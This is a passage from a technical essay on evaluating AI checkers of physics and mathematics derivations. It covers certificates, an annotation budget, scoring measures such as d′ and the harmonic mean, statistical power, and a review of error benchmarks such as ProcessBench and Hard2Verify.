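An independent calculation supports the old formula without using the disputed integral. It uses the way W loops change the strength of the electric charge with distance, and it shows that F must approach 7 when the Higgs is much lighter than the W. The old formula tends to 7 in this limit and the new one to 5. For the actual masses, F is about 8.3 in the old formula and 6.3 in the new one, which leaves out the 2. After subtracting about 1.8 for the top quark, leaving out the 2 would roughly halve the decay rate. The rate measured at the Large Hadron Collider is within about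 10% of the standard prediction, which includes the 2, but this evidence was not available in 2011 because the Higgs boson had not yet been discovered.

If an item writer had asked one of these seven physicists to label the averaging step, the label would have depended on which physicist they asked. Asking more experts might not have helped, but the value of 7 would have. The problem statement would also have to require that the result respect the gauge symmetry of electromagnetism, because a divergent integral like this has no definite value until one specifies which symmetries the calculation must preserve.

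### What certificates can and cannot settle

Numerical certificates take the least work to produce. One discrepancy well above the numerical error shows that a step is false, but agreement at many points is much weaker evidence that a general claim is true.

The potential energy with which Tooby-Smith refuted the theorem about two Higgs fields is a good example. Along the direction at angle θ from the critical one, it is

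V = −K sin θ + K²(1 − cos θ)²,

where K measures the size of the fields. The lowest value along that direction is −¼ cot²(θ/2), which falls without limit as θ approaches 0. A program that tries one direction every 10 degrees will report a minimum of −33, and one that tries every degree will report −3,283. That would alert a careful user. But the second minimum is at K ≈ 376,000. If the program stops at K = 1,000, it reports about −75 however finely it divides the angles. The result seems to have converged, and it supports the wrong conclusion. A numerical certificate therefore has to vary every cutoff, including those that seem generous.

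Comparing answers numerically solves the problem with the rope tension, because equivalent formulas give equal numbers. Chandra and colleagues converted their symbolic answers to numbers for this reason. Numerical comparison doesn't resolve ambiguous conventions, though, and they later found two prompts with this flaw. Ansari and colleagues found a question about a magnetic model that didn't specify whether its spins were Pauli matrices or half of them, a choice that changes the energy by a factor of four.

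Computer algebra can check a formula for all values of its symbols at once. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics*, built a checker that does this step by step. A language model reads a solution, picks out each calculation and writes a short program for SymPy, a free algebra system. The model then compares the output with the solution's next line and judges the logic itself. For each of 36 graduate and research-level problems, they generated 50 solutions and used the checker to choose among them. This improved results by up to 22% over other ways of choosing.

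But SymPy runs only the calculations that the language model writes. If those leave out a surface term that was dropped from the derivation, the output can seem to confirm a wrong result, as in the box example. This is another reason to have a physicist write down the validity condition.

A proof assistant covers every case, including those that a numerical scan would miss. But it only accepts a proof or doesn't, which matters for the three labels because a missing proof can mean either a justification gap or a false claim. Tooby-Smith could call the theorem false only after he had constructed the counterexample and proved in Lean that its energy has no lower bound. He also proved a correct test, which in the earlier notation requires that J₄ is never negative and that a single constant C satisfies J₂² ≤ C·J₄ in every direction where J₂ is negative. In the counterexample, J₂²/J₄ grows without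 limit near the critical direction, so no such constant exists.

Tooby-Smith chose the paper because its mathematical style made it seem easy to formalize and likely to be right. As far as he knows, this is the first nontrivial error in a physics research paper found through formalization, and the paper was among the first that anyone tried to formalize. One case is too few to estimate an error rate, but it is a reason not to treat twenty years of citations as proof that a paper is correct. Maniatis, von Manteuffel and colleagues agreed that there was an error. In the current version of *Stability and Symmetry Breaking in the General Two-Higgs-Doublet Model*, they thank Tooby-Smith, add the missing condition and amend the theorem.

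Lean also can't check whether the formal definitions describe the intended physics. Tooby-Smith used little AI, so a person wrote and checked every definition. A language model could translate derivations into Lean much faster, but a physicist would then have to read the definitions, which would bring back some of the labelling work.

### A budget for 200 matched pairs

Hard2Verify provides a starting point for estimating annotation time. Its annotation took more than 500 hours for 200 solutions with 1,860 steps, or about 2.5 hours per solution and 16 minutes per step. Most of the annotators had advanced graduate training in mathematics. Each solution had an initial annotation and three reviews, so each of the four passes took a little under 40 minutes on average.

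A set of 200 matched pairs contains 400 derivations. At the same rate, labelling them would take 1,000 hours, before counting the time to write them. The budget below is an estimate and rests on these assumptions:

- Each derivation has about ten steps and is at the level of a graduate course.
- Two experts read each derivation independently, and each reading takes 45 minutes.
- They disagree on 29% of derivations, the rate in the Yale audit, and a third expert spends an hour on each of those.
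- Everyone earns $100 an hour.

The right-hand column assumes that physicists write 40 templates and a program produces five pairs from each. Two experts then fully read one pair per template, and one expert spends 15 minutes on each of the other derivations.

| Task | 200 separate pairs, hours | 40 templates, hours |
|---|---|---|
| Writing both members of each pair | 600 | 320 |
| Programming the certificates | 200 | 120 |
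| Two full readings | 600 | 120 |
| Short checks | 0 | 80 |
| Settling disagreements | 114 | 23 |
| Total | 1,514 | 663 |
| Cost at $100 an hour | $151,400 | $66,300 |

Each separate pair takes 3 hours to write and 1 hour to certify. A template takes 6 hours to write and 3 hours to certify, plus half an hour for each additional pair. Templates save more than half the money, but 40 templates cover far fewer physical situations than 200 separate pairs, and five pairs from one template are not five independent tests.

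The reading time is the least certain assumption. Schwartz needed hours to confirm that one formula was wrong in a calculation he knew well. At 3 hours per reading, the separate pairs would take 3,314 hours and cost about $331,000. Suitable readers may also be hard to find at any price. Ansari and colleagues reviewed only 56 of the 70 challenges in one research-level benchmark because they lacked experts in the remaining subfields. It therefore makes sense to start with derivations that many physicists can read and add research-level ones later.

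Computing is cheap by comparison. Running GPT-6 Astra with web access on all 50 research problems in TheoPhysEval cost $116. At that rate, having such a model work through all 400 derivations as an extra reader would cost around $1,000.

### Using experts only where they are needed

Nie and colleagues developed a way to reduce the reading. They separate finding an error in a long solution from judging a specific objection, because they consider the second task easier.

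A language model first splits the solution into halves and, where it makes sense, splits those again. It looks for errors in the whole solution and in each piece, with the full text always in view. Then a validator, which can be the same model, considers each proposed error 16 times, each time voting that it is not real, minor or substantial. The solution's score is the largest share of "substantial" votes that any one proposed error receives. The method rejects solutions that score above a threshold, and experts read the rest. The threshold limits how many valid solutions the method may wrongly reject.

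They compared this with asking the model 16 times whether the whole solution is right. They used a fairly weak open model, gpt-oss-120b, to imitate problems that are hard for the checker. The table gives the share of invalid solutions each method rejected while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of valid ones.

| Benchmark | Voting on whole solutions | Separate search and validation |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam problems | 38.4% | 70.4% |
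| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% |
| Research-level proofs | 35.9% | 58.0% |

On average, experts would have had 46% fewer invalid solutions to read. Training the validator on examples of real and spurious objections raised this to 57%, although the trained validator did slightly worse on Hard2Verify. These results are somewhat optimistic because Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same solutions they evaluated the method on. In a fairer trial on the Putnam problems, they set the threshold using 100 other valid solutions, and the method rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and 2 of 50 valid ones.

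All of this work is in mathematics, and nobody seems to have tried it on physics derivations. A physics validator would need a severity policy that tolerates ordinary gaps in justification. Otherwise, it would uphold objections to every unexplained standard move.

For a test set, the method seems most useful for checking derivations that are supposed to be correct. When Nie and colleagues ran it with stronger models on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI, it found nontrivial mistakes in every one. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions still held after revision. An item writer could run the same search on each source derivation before planting an error, and ask a physicist to examine only the objections that the validator upholds. Someone who hasn't seen the model's objections would still need to read the random sample of undisputed labels in full.

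## Scoring misses and false alarms

A checker can fail by missing errors or by rejecting sound derivations. Once every derivation has a label, both kinds of failure can be counted, but formulas that combine the counts differently can rank the same two checkers in opposite orders.

### Four rates

The detection rate H is the share of flawed derivations that a checker rejects, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sound derivations that it rejects. The localization rate is the share of flawed derivations for which the checker identifies the first wrong step, so it can't exceed H. The pair score is the share of matched pairs in which the checker rejects the flawed derivation and accepts the sound one.

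Papers name these rates differently. Zhou and colleagues treat acceptance as the positive result, so their "true positive rate" is the accuracy on sound solutions (1 − F), not the detection rate.

Suppose a checker ignores the physics and rejects each derivation with probability p. It gets a pair right with probability

p(1 − p) = ¼ − (p − ½)²,

which is at most 25%. It would be natural to conclude that a checker scoring below 25% knows nothing, but that isn't so. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, gave 68 language models pairs of computer functions, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw fixed. A coin toss would have beaten 65 of the models. For 64 of the 68, the two versions received the same verdict more often than independent guessing would produce, which suggests that the verdict depended mostly on the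 code they shared.

Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore also count reversed pairs, in which the model accepts the flawed version and rejects the fixed one. Guessing produces as many reversed pairs as correct ones whatever p is, so the difference between the two shares, which they call the net score, averages zero for a guesser. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 got 17.7% of pairs right and reversed 1.9%, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B got 20.7% right and reversed 11.2%. The small model has the better pair score and the worse net score. For 37 of the 68 models, the net score was statistically indistinguishable from zero. (Half of these pairs have labels inferred from the fix, without a test run to confirm the flaw, so bad labels may explain part of the low scores.)

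The net score always equals H − F, because a pair with two rejections adds equally to both rates. H and F alone don't determine the pair score.

### Two checkers on 200 pairs

Consider two imaginary checkers that each judge 200 matched pairs. Checker A is strict and checker B is lenient.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed derivations rejected | 150 of 200 | 110 of 200 |
| Sound derivations rejected | 60 of 200 | 16 of 200 |
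| Net score, H − F | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.724 | 0.688 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.20 | 1.53 |
| Bias c | −0.08 | +0.64 |

With these counts, A's pair score can range from 45% to 70%, and B's from 47% to 55%. Below, A gets 100 pairs right and B gets 96.

The harmonic mean comes from Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROCESSBENCH*, who chose it because it penalizes both excessive criticism and an inability to find errors. It combines the accuracy on flawed items, a, with the accuracy on sound items, b:

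harmonic mean = 2ab/(a + b).

For A this is 2 × 0.75 × 0.70/1.45 = 0.724. The score is zero if either accuracy is zero, so a checker that rejects everything scores zero.

Zheng and colleagues call this quantity F1, which is confusing because F1 usually means the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are correct. When half the derivations in a set are flawed, a checker that rejects everything has a usual F1 of 0.67. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's main set, GPT-5.2 rejected both versions in 82% of pairs. It had the highest usual F1 of the seven models they accessed through an API, but its pair score was 11%.

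ProcessBench counts a flawed solution as correctly judged only if the checker names the first wrong step. The table doesn't apply this requirement. Some of A's 150 rejections are probably lucky, since a checker that objects to 30% of sound twins will raise many of the same objections to their flawed copies. If A names the first wrong step in 120 cases and B in 100, A loses its lead, with a harmonic mean of 0.646 to B's 0.648.

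The last two rows use signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain the model behind it. Each derivation gives the checker some amount of evidence of an error. The amounts follow one bell curve for sound derivations and another, further to the right, for flawed ones. The checker rejects whatever lies above its threshold. Sensitivity d′ is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations, and bias c is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between them. With z(x) as the point on a standard bell curve that has a share x of the area to its left,

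d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

For A, z(0.75) = 0.674 and z(0.30) = −0.524, so d′ = 1.20. For B, the values are 0.126 and −1.405, so d′ = 1.53. A negative c means a bias toward rejecting derivations, and a positive c means a bias toward accepting them.

A has the higher harmonic mean, although B has the higher d′. The harmonic mean favors checkers that are about equally accurate on flawed and sound derivations, and A's threshold is close to that point. B separates the two kinds better but accepts too many derivations to score as well on the harmonic mean. If the model is right, lowering B's threshold until it also rejected 30% of sound derivations would raise its detection rate to 84%, compared with A's 75%. If both thresholds were set for equal accuracy on flawed and sound derivations, the harmonic means would be 0.73 for A and 0.78 for B. Some published comparisons involve this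 kind of tuning. Zheng and colleagues set the threshold for process reward models that output a numerical score to maximize the harmonic mean on their easiest problems, while the prompted critic models had no threshold to set.

Thresholds also shift unintentionally. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five language models audited restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's criteria. When each recommendation came with a detailed account of the checks supposedly made, accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. The models still caught nearly every bad recommendation, and d′ rose slightly, from 2.42 to 2.66, but the share of good recommendations they rejected rose from 39% to 60%.

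Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, found that three open models raised fewer false alarms on ProcessBench, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points, when the conversation already contained a finished check and repair of a different solution. The bias c moved towards leniency in all 15 combinations of model and prompt wording. d′ did not change detectably in any of them, though the test was only half as sensitive to changes in d′ as to changes in c. Every checker in a comparison therefore needs the same prompt and the same preceding context.

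The model behind d′ assumes that both bell curves have the same width. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that yes-or-no verdicts can't test this assumption, and that d′ changes with the threshold if it is false. One can test it by asking the checker to rate its confidence in each verdict and calculating H and F at every possible confidence cutoff. Changing a setting to move the threshold may also change sensitivity. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) found that sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, affected both.

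If a checker rejects no sound derivations, d′ has no finite value, because z(0) is minus infinity. *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices of the signal detection* (Suero, Privado and Botella, 2017) describes a common correction that adds 0.5 to each count of rejections and 1 to each total. With this correction, a checker that rejects 110 flawed derivations and no sound ones has a d′ of 2.93. A single false alarm lowers it to 2.56, which is a larger difference than the one between A and B. Near-perfect checkers are therefore better compared by their raw counts.

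### What an alarm is worth

Half the derivations in a set of matched pairs are flawed. Where people use a checker, the share that are flawed, or base rate, may be much lower, and this affects how far one can trust an alarm. With a base rate r, the share of alarms that point to a real error is

rH/[rH + (1 − r)F].

If 2% of 1,000 derivations are flawed, 20 are flawed and 980 are sound. Checker A rejects 15 of the flawed derivations and 294 of the sound ones, so about 5% of its rejections are correct. Checker B rejects 11 flawed derivations and about 78 sound ones, so about 12% of its rejections are correct.

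| Base rate | Real alarms, A | Real alarms, B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 87% |
| 20% | 38% | 63% |
| 2% | 5% | 12% |

B's alarms are more trustworthy at every base rate, but B misses 9 of the 20 errors, while A misses only 5. At this base rate, A catches those four extra errors at the expense of 216 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a miss is more than 54 times as harmful as a false alarm. If a physicist needs half an hour to dismiss a false alarm, a miss would have to waste more than 27 hours, which an error in a paper's central formula could easily do. At a base rate of 50%, the break-even ratio is 1.1. Chen and colleagues did the same calculation for their auditors, with equal numbers of good and bad recommendations. The detailed accounts eliminated the last 1.4% of misses, but this was worth the extra false alarms only if a miss was about fifteen times as harmful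 as a false alarm.

One can also use a checker to estimate how often two models make errors, without reading the individual alarms. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that the right measure for this is H − F, known in medical testing as Youden's J. If one model's derivations are flawed 10% of the time and another's 20%, checker A rejects 34.5% of the first model's and 39% of the second's. The true 10-point difference shrinks to 4.5 points, which is 10 times A's J of 0.45. Collot and colleagues prefer to report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative items, which ranks checkers as J does. Neither depends on the base rate, unlike overall accuracy and the usual F1. In one of their examples, where 8.3% of items were violations, the usual F1 and overall accuracy both favoured the judge with the lower J.

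| Use | Measure | Better here |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out whether a checker distinguishes a valid move from an invalid one | Pair score, with the share of reversed pairs | Too close to call |
| Choosing a checker whose threshold one can adjust | d′, or the full curve of H against F | B |
| Screening many derivations that are mostly sound | Share of alarms that are real, at the expected base rate | B |
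| Checking a result where a miss would be very expensive | Detection rate, with the hours needed to read the alarms | A |
| Comparing the error rates of models that write derivations | H − F | Too close to call |
| Comparison with published mathematics scores | Harmonic mean, with localization | Depends on localization |

### False alarms over many steps

A process reward model judges every step, and people who use critic models often ask for a verdict on each line. A small false-alarm rate per step can then produce a large one per derivation. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps and its mistakes are independent, it accepts a sound 20-step derivation with probability 0.98²⁰ = 0.67, so it rejects a third of them. With 50 steps, it rejects 64%. To keep the rate for 20-step derivations at B's 8%, a checker must wrongly reject no more than about 0.4% of sound steps.

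Treating false alarms on different lines as independent is a simplification. A checker confused by a derivation's notation may object to five lines in a row and to nothing in the next ten derivations, so fewer derivations may contain a false alarm than independence would predict. The risk also varies by line, because a strict checker can find more to object to in a standard move than in a line of algebra. The false alarm rate per derivation therefore has to be measured on whole sound derivations.

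Early false alarms lower the localization rate too. Suppose the planted error is in step 15 and the checker always catches it on reaching that step. If the checker's false alarm rate is 2% per step, it will flag one of the 14 earlier steps about a quarter of the time and so report the wrong location. A test set should spread its planted errors over early and late steps, and any groups of flawed derivations being compared should have similar lengths.

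### How far 200 pairs can separate two checkers

With 200 derivations of each kind, the 95% confidence intervals for the detection rates are 69–80% for A and 48–62% for B. For the false-alarm rates, they are 24–37% for A and 5–13% for B. These are Wilson intervals, which work better than the textbook formula near 0% and 100%. The uncertainty matters most at low base rates. At a 2% base rate, the uncertainty in B's false-alarm rate alone means that anywhere from 8% to 18% of its alarms could be real.

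Suero and colleagues give an approximate formula for the variance of d′,

H(1 − H)/[N φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F)/[N φ(z(F))²],

where φ is the height of the bell curve and N the number of derivations of each kind. The standard errors come out as 0.13 for A and 0.16 for B. If one treats the checkers' results as independent, the difference of 0.33 has a standard error of 0.21, so it could well be chance. The harmonic means differ by only one standard error. The reversed ranking that makes this example interesting would not be a finding if these were real checkers. About 600 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a d′ difference of this size.

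Treating the results as independent wastes information, because both checkers judged the same items. McNemar's test uses the pairing. It ignores items that both checkers get right or both get wrong, and counts the b items that only one gets right and the c items that only the other does. If the checkers are equally good, b and c should be about equal. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual statistic,

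χ² = (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c),

which should exceed 3.84 by chance only about 5% of the time. For small counts, one calculates the exact probability of a split at least as uneven as b to c in fair coin tosses.

On the flawed derivations, A is right on 40 more than B. The total b + c can't be above 140, so χ² is at least 10.9. On the sound derivations, B is right on 44 more than A, and χ² is at least 24. Both differences are statistically significant however the two checkers' mistakes overlap. On the pair score, A leads by 100 to 96. Even in the case most favourable to A, where B gets no pair right that A misses and A gets four right that B misses, the exact p-value is 12.5%. So 200 pairs are enough to establish that A is stricter than B, but not that either is better at telling twins apart.

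*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest difference that McNemar's test has an 80% chance of detecting. It is about 2.8√(D/n), where n is the number of items and D is the share that only one checker gets right. If only one of A and B is right on 28% of the 200 pairs, the smallest detectable difference is 10.5 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 880 pairs.

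These numbers hold only if the pairs are independent, and pairs from the same template are not. The smaller budget in the previous section had 40 templates with five pairs each. If results within a template correlate at 0.5, the usual correction divides the 200 pairs by 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so they carry about as much information as 67 independent pairs. A simple remedy is to bootstrap by template, recalculating the scores many times on randomly drawn templates and keeping each template's five pairs together.

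Repeated runs also matter, because a model's total score can barely change while many of its individual verdicts do. When Yang and Wang retested Opus 5 on 18 disks spinning too fast to survive, it rejected 8 instead of 9, but it gave the same verdict on only 11 of the 18. Cichoń and Dmitruk asked each model three times and took the majority verdict, which seems a reasonable minimum.

### Real errors and justification gaps

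The labels are sometimes wrong, and a good checker will find some of the places where they are. One of Abram's four outcomes, introduced earlier, is finding a real error that nobody planted. The only outcomes Abram counts as failures are flagging a correct step and missing the planted error. A checker can also produce more than one outcome at once, for example by finding an unplanted error and missing the planted one.

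| The checker | Automatic score | Score after review |
|---|---|---|
| Names the planted error | Hit | Hit |
| Misses the planted error | Miss | Miss |
| Calls a correct step false | False alarm | False alarm |
| Finds a real error that nobody planted | False alarm | Correct, and the label changes |
| Points out a justification gap | False alarm | Counted separately |

Someone has to review every objection that doesn't match a planted error. The reviewer should not know which checker raised it, and should first try to settle it with a certificate for the disputed step. If the step is false, any change to the label applies to every checker. Twins share most of their lines, so the error is usually in both, and the organizers then have to repair or drop the pair. An error only in the flawed derivation becomes the new first wrong step if it comes before the planted one; otherwise the label stays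 the same.

A checker that finds an unplanted error deserves credit, but in a separate count, because nobody knows how many such errors the set contains and so no detection rate can be calculated. Every checker's objections also need to be reviewed with the same care. Otherwise, a checker whose apparent false alarms got a second look will seem better than the others.

In the example, this means reviewing 116 objections, 76 on sound derivations and 40 on flawed ones where the checker flagged the wrong step. At 15 minutes each, that is 29 hours. Some of the 40 may deserve credit, for example if the checker flags line 5 of the box derivation but its explanation identifies the surface term dropped in line 4.

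Mazaheri and Mazaheri examined 50 apparent false alarms by one model on ProcessBench. One of them judged 41 of the alarms plainly wrong, 8 defensible under a stricter reading of the solution and 1 a probable mistake in the label. Bad labels hardly affect the measured false-alarm rate of a weak checker like this one, but they can account for most of an excellent checker's apparent false alarms. If 4 of 200 derivations labeled sound contain real errors, a perfect checker will have a measured false-alarm rate of 2%. At a 2% base rate of errors, about half its alarms would then seem false.

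Of the 8 defensible objections, 7 were among the 20 objections to a solution's logic, and none were among the 21 to its arithmetic or algebra. Whether a standard move needs more explanation is a question about logic, so defensible objections should be more common in physics derivations.

A checker can avoid many false alarms by labelling each objection "false" or "gap", in line with the three labels for steps. Only "false" counts as a rejection, so calling a true but unexplained step false is a false alarm, but calling it a gap is not. If the checker answers "gap" to a planted error, the objection is reasonable but doesn't identify the error, so it counts as a miss, though the number of such cases is worth reporting. A checker that called everything a gap would get a pair score of zero, because it would never reject a flawed twin.

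The rule for scoring gap objections, or requests for a reason, can affect the results as much as the choice of checker. If 24 of A's 60 false alarms and 10 of its 150 detections were gap objections, no longer counting them as false alarms or detections would raise its d′ from 1.20 to 1.44, close to B's. The results should also include the share of sound derivations that received a gap objection, since each objection takes a reader's time.

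Checkers confuse unconfirmed claims with false ones. In Chen and colleagues' study, when every review named its restaurant, about half of the auditors' false alarms came from treating a criterion that no review confirmed as one that the restaurant failed. Scoring checkers on ProcessBench may encourage this, because Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error if it affects the solution's validity.

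### Results for each type of move

A single score for the whole set can hide failure on one type of move. When Yang and Wang asked Gemini 3.8 Flash for a full set of results, it rejected 2 of 20 overloaded beams and 17 of 18 overspeeding disks, with no false alarms on the valid versions of either. A retest gave nearly the same counts, 1 and 16. The combined detection rate in the first test was 50%, though the separate rates were 10% for beams and 94% for disks. A physicist who saw only the combined rate would overestimate the model on beams and underestimate it on disks. A derivation checker could similarly catch most errors involving surface terms and miss most involving saddle points, and its combined score would then depend mostly on how many pairs of each the set contained.

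Reporting by type makes the samples small. Dividing 200 pairs among the seven types of move in the two previous sections on physics, which include swapped limits and surface terms, leaves about 29 pairs for each. If a checker gets half of them right, the 95% interval for its pair score runs from 33% to 67%. At the same rate of disagreement as before, the smallest detectable difference between two checkers is 28 points. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages with about 26 test items in each, doesn't rank systems by language for this reason. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing fairness, gives an interval but no significance test for any group with fewer than 25 pairs.

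Testing seven types separately also risks chance findings, since two equally good checkers would differ "significantly" on at least one type about 30% of the time. Yang and Wang use Holm's correction, which with seven tests requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/7, the next below 0.05/6, and so on until one fails. With 200 pairs, it seems best to compare checkers on the whole set and report the counts and intervals for each move without ranking the checkers on them. Showing that a checker is reliable on surface terms in particular requires a few hundred pairs about surface terms.

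## Benchmarks of errors that models made in mathematics

Researchers can collect solutions that models wrote and ask experts to mark the errors, instead of planting errors themselves. The marked errors are ones that models really make, but researchers don't control which kinds appear. Mathematics has several large sets of such solutions, and they provide the best evidence so far on how strict or lenient models are as checkers.

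An early benchmark, BIG-Bench Mistake (2023), records the first mistake in models' answers to puzzles such as sorting words or tracking shuffled objects. MR-Ben (2024) extended the idea to several subjects, including physics. But Pandit and colleagues rate its questions as easy and the models that answered them as weak, so it is a poor guide to research-level derivations.

### Where the solutions come from

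Zheng and colleagues released ProcessBench in December 2024. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote its 3,400 solutions to problems from four existing collections, which range from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad problems. Half of the solutions reach the right final answer, but experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of these for the grade-school problems and in 51.8% for the hardest collection. On hard problems, a right answer is therefore weak evidence that the steps are correct. Of all 3,400 solutions, 2,221 contain an error.

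Hard2Verify followed in October 2025 with stronger models and harder problems. Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems from ten competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 attempt them. Most of the problems ask for a proof or another open-ended answer, so a checker can't just compare the result with a memorized one. Of the 200 solutions, 158 contain an error. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 72, and only 4 of those are entirely correct.

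In the most recent of the three benchmarks, *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (July 2026), Kong, Wu and colleagues collected 888 model-written proofs for problems from university exams, doctoral qualifying exams, textbooks and a student contest. They had one model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, judge each proof several times and kept the plausible proofs that it accepted on some attempts and rejected on others. This removes trivial cases, but it leaves only valid proofs that the model sometimes rejects, so false-alarm rates on ordinary valid proofs are probably lower.

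### What counts as an error

ProcessBench labels only the first wrong step. Three experts with doctoral-level training examined each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same label. For the hardest collection, the first three agreed on 80% of the valid solutions that ended up in the set but on only 48% of the flawed ones. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of all solutions because no three experts agreed. The discarded solutions probably include many where one expert saw an error and another saw only a missing explanation, which would be some of the most interesting cases for a physics test set.

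Hard2Verify labels every step and counts a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake. In the flawed box derivation from the section on building test items, this rule would make lines 4 to 7 wrong, although lines 5 to 7 follow correctly from line 4. A checker that flagged only line 4 would be scored as missing three of the four wrong lines. Competitions may be right to mark solutions this way, but the rule penalizes a checker for locating the error precisely.

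Kong and colleagues found that the first error in a model's proof is often a slip that doesn't break the argument. Their annotators therefore read on to the first fatal error, one that does, and list the recoverable errors before it. Recoverable errors include notation slips, minor algebra mistakes and small omitted justifications. A proof counts as correct only if it has no errors of either kind.

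One of their examples contains a step that a physicist might label very differently. The task was to set up a variational problem and show that a circle has the smallest perimeter of all smooth closed curves with a given area. The model's proof shows that the circle is the only stationary curve, meaning that small changes of shape leave its perimeter unchanged to first order, and then concludes that the circle is the minimum. The annotators called this step fatal because the proof never shows that a minimum exists.

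Physicists make this move all the time when they solve the condition for a stationary energy and take the solution to be the lowest state without proving that a lowest state exists. For the circle the conclusion is true, so under the three labels proposed earlier the step is a justification gap. The same step would give a false conclusion if the problem asked for the *largest* perimeter at a given area. The circle would still be the only stationary curve, so it would be taken as the maximum, but there is no maximum. A strip 100 units long and 0.01 wide has a perimeter of about 200, while a circle with the same area has a perimeter of about 3.5. Under the rule that made the original step fatal, both versions are wrong, so the pair couldn't test whether a checker can tell them apart.

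### Scores at release and since

On ProcessBench, OpenAI's o1-mini scored higher than GPT-4o and the best open model, QwQ-32B-Preview. The process reward models of the time did worse than general models given only a prompt. A later process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, reached a harmonic mean of 78.3. Zhou and colleagues report 2026 scores of up to 72.3, but only for fairly small or older models, so these scores don't show how well current models can do.

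Hard2Verify was much harder for most models. The same process reward model's score for finding the first error fell to 37.3, and Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 58.0 to 2.5. Llama's published averages correspond to finding the first error in 2 of the 158 flawed solutions and accepting 41 of the 42 correct ones. Pandit and colleagues found that weaker checkers generally accept nearly everything, so their detection rate drops sharply and their false-alarm rate approaches zero.

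GPT-5 did best at release, scoring 69.7 for naming the first wrong step. Its averages correspond to finding the right step in 99 of the 158 flawed solutions and raising false alarms on 9 of the 42 correct ones. It scored 75.7 when it had to label every step and Pandit and colleagues took the first one it marked as wrong. The same labels scored 89.5 for judging only whether the whole solution was right, equivalent to rejecting 148 flawed solutions and 6 correct ones. Nie and colleagues later found that 5 of the 42 supposedly correct solutions were invalid, so up to 5 of those 6 false alarms may have been correct rejections. Even if all 42 had been correct, they would be too few to measure the false alarm rate well, since 9 false alarms out of 42 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 36%.

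The strongest later result comes from Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*. They ran GPT-5.4 mini eight times on each solution and counted a step as wrong if any run flagged it. This found around 90% of the wrong steps. The figure isn't comparable with the harmonic means above because it doesn't account for false alarms.

Barkallah and colleagues, though, reduced the false alarms without finding fewer errors. Their method has the model rewrite the proof as short blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and check the blocks one at a time. A further call then selects the objections that matter, using a written description of how strict to be. This could suit physics, because the condition that makes a standard move valid is often an unstated premise. It is an open question whether a model would state the right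 condition when rewriting a physics derivation.

For AdvancedMathBench, Kong and colleagues report two scores. One uses only the checker's verdict on the whole proof. For the other, stricter score, a model compares the checker's explanation with the experts' notes and gives partial credit if the checker rejected a flawed proof for the wrong reason. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest stricter score, a harmonic mean of 65.1, followed by GPT-5.5 with 64.9. GPT-5.5 scored 76.0 on verdicts alone, so many of its correct rejections evidently came with a wrong or incomplete diagnosis.

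The verdicts also allow one to calculate the sensitivity d′ from the previous section.

| Model | Flawed proofs rejected | Valid proofs rejected | Harmonic mean | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 73.3% | 21.1% | 76.0 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 21.9% | 74.1 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 6.0% | 64.4 | 1.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.7% | 4.8% | 55.0 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 3.6% | 54.4 | 1.5 |

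The harmonic means differ by more than 20 points, but d′ is between 1.2 and 1.5 for ten of the 11 model settings that Kong and colleagues tested. The exception is GPT-5.2, at 0.8. If the bell-curve model holds, the ranking mostly reflects how strict each model is, and Opus 4.8 can tell valid proofs from flawed ones about as well as GPT-5.5 can but accepts more of both. The scores that require a correct explanation don't show whether the models differ in strictness or in ability, because a lenient checker loses credit for every flawed proof it accepts.

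Kong and colleagues also trained a checker that seems more sensitive. On 94 proofs held out of its training, it scored 82.1 on verdicts, against 70.6 for GPT-5.5, and its d′ was about 1.9, against 1.2. At one stage of training, additional expert labels, mostly on flawed proofs, had made the checker reject 43% of valid proofs. Kong and colleagues then had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' corrections, and added about 1,200 of the repaired proofs to the training data. The checker then rejected only 19% of valid proofs, while its detection rate for flawed ones fell only from 80% to 77%. A flawed proof and its repaired version are nearly a matched pair, so this is some evidence that checkers need such pairs in training as well as in tests.

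### Valid proofs that a strict checker rejects

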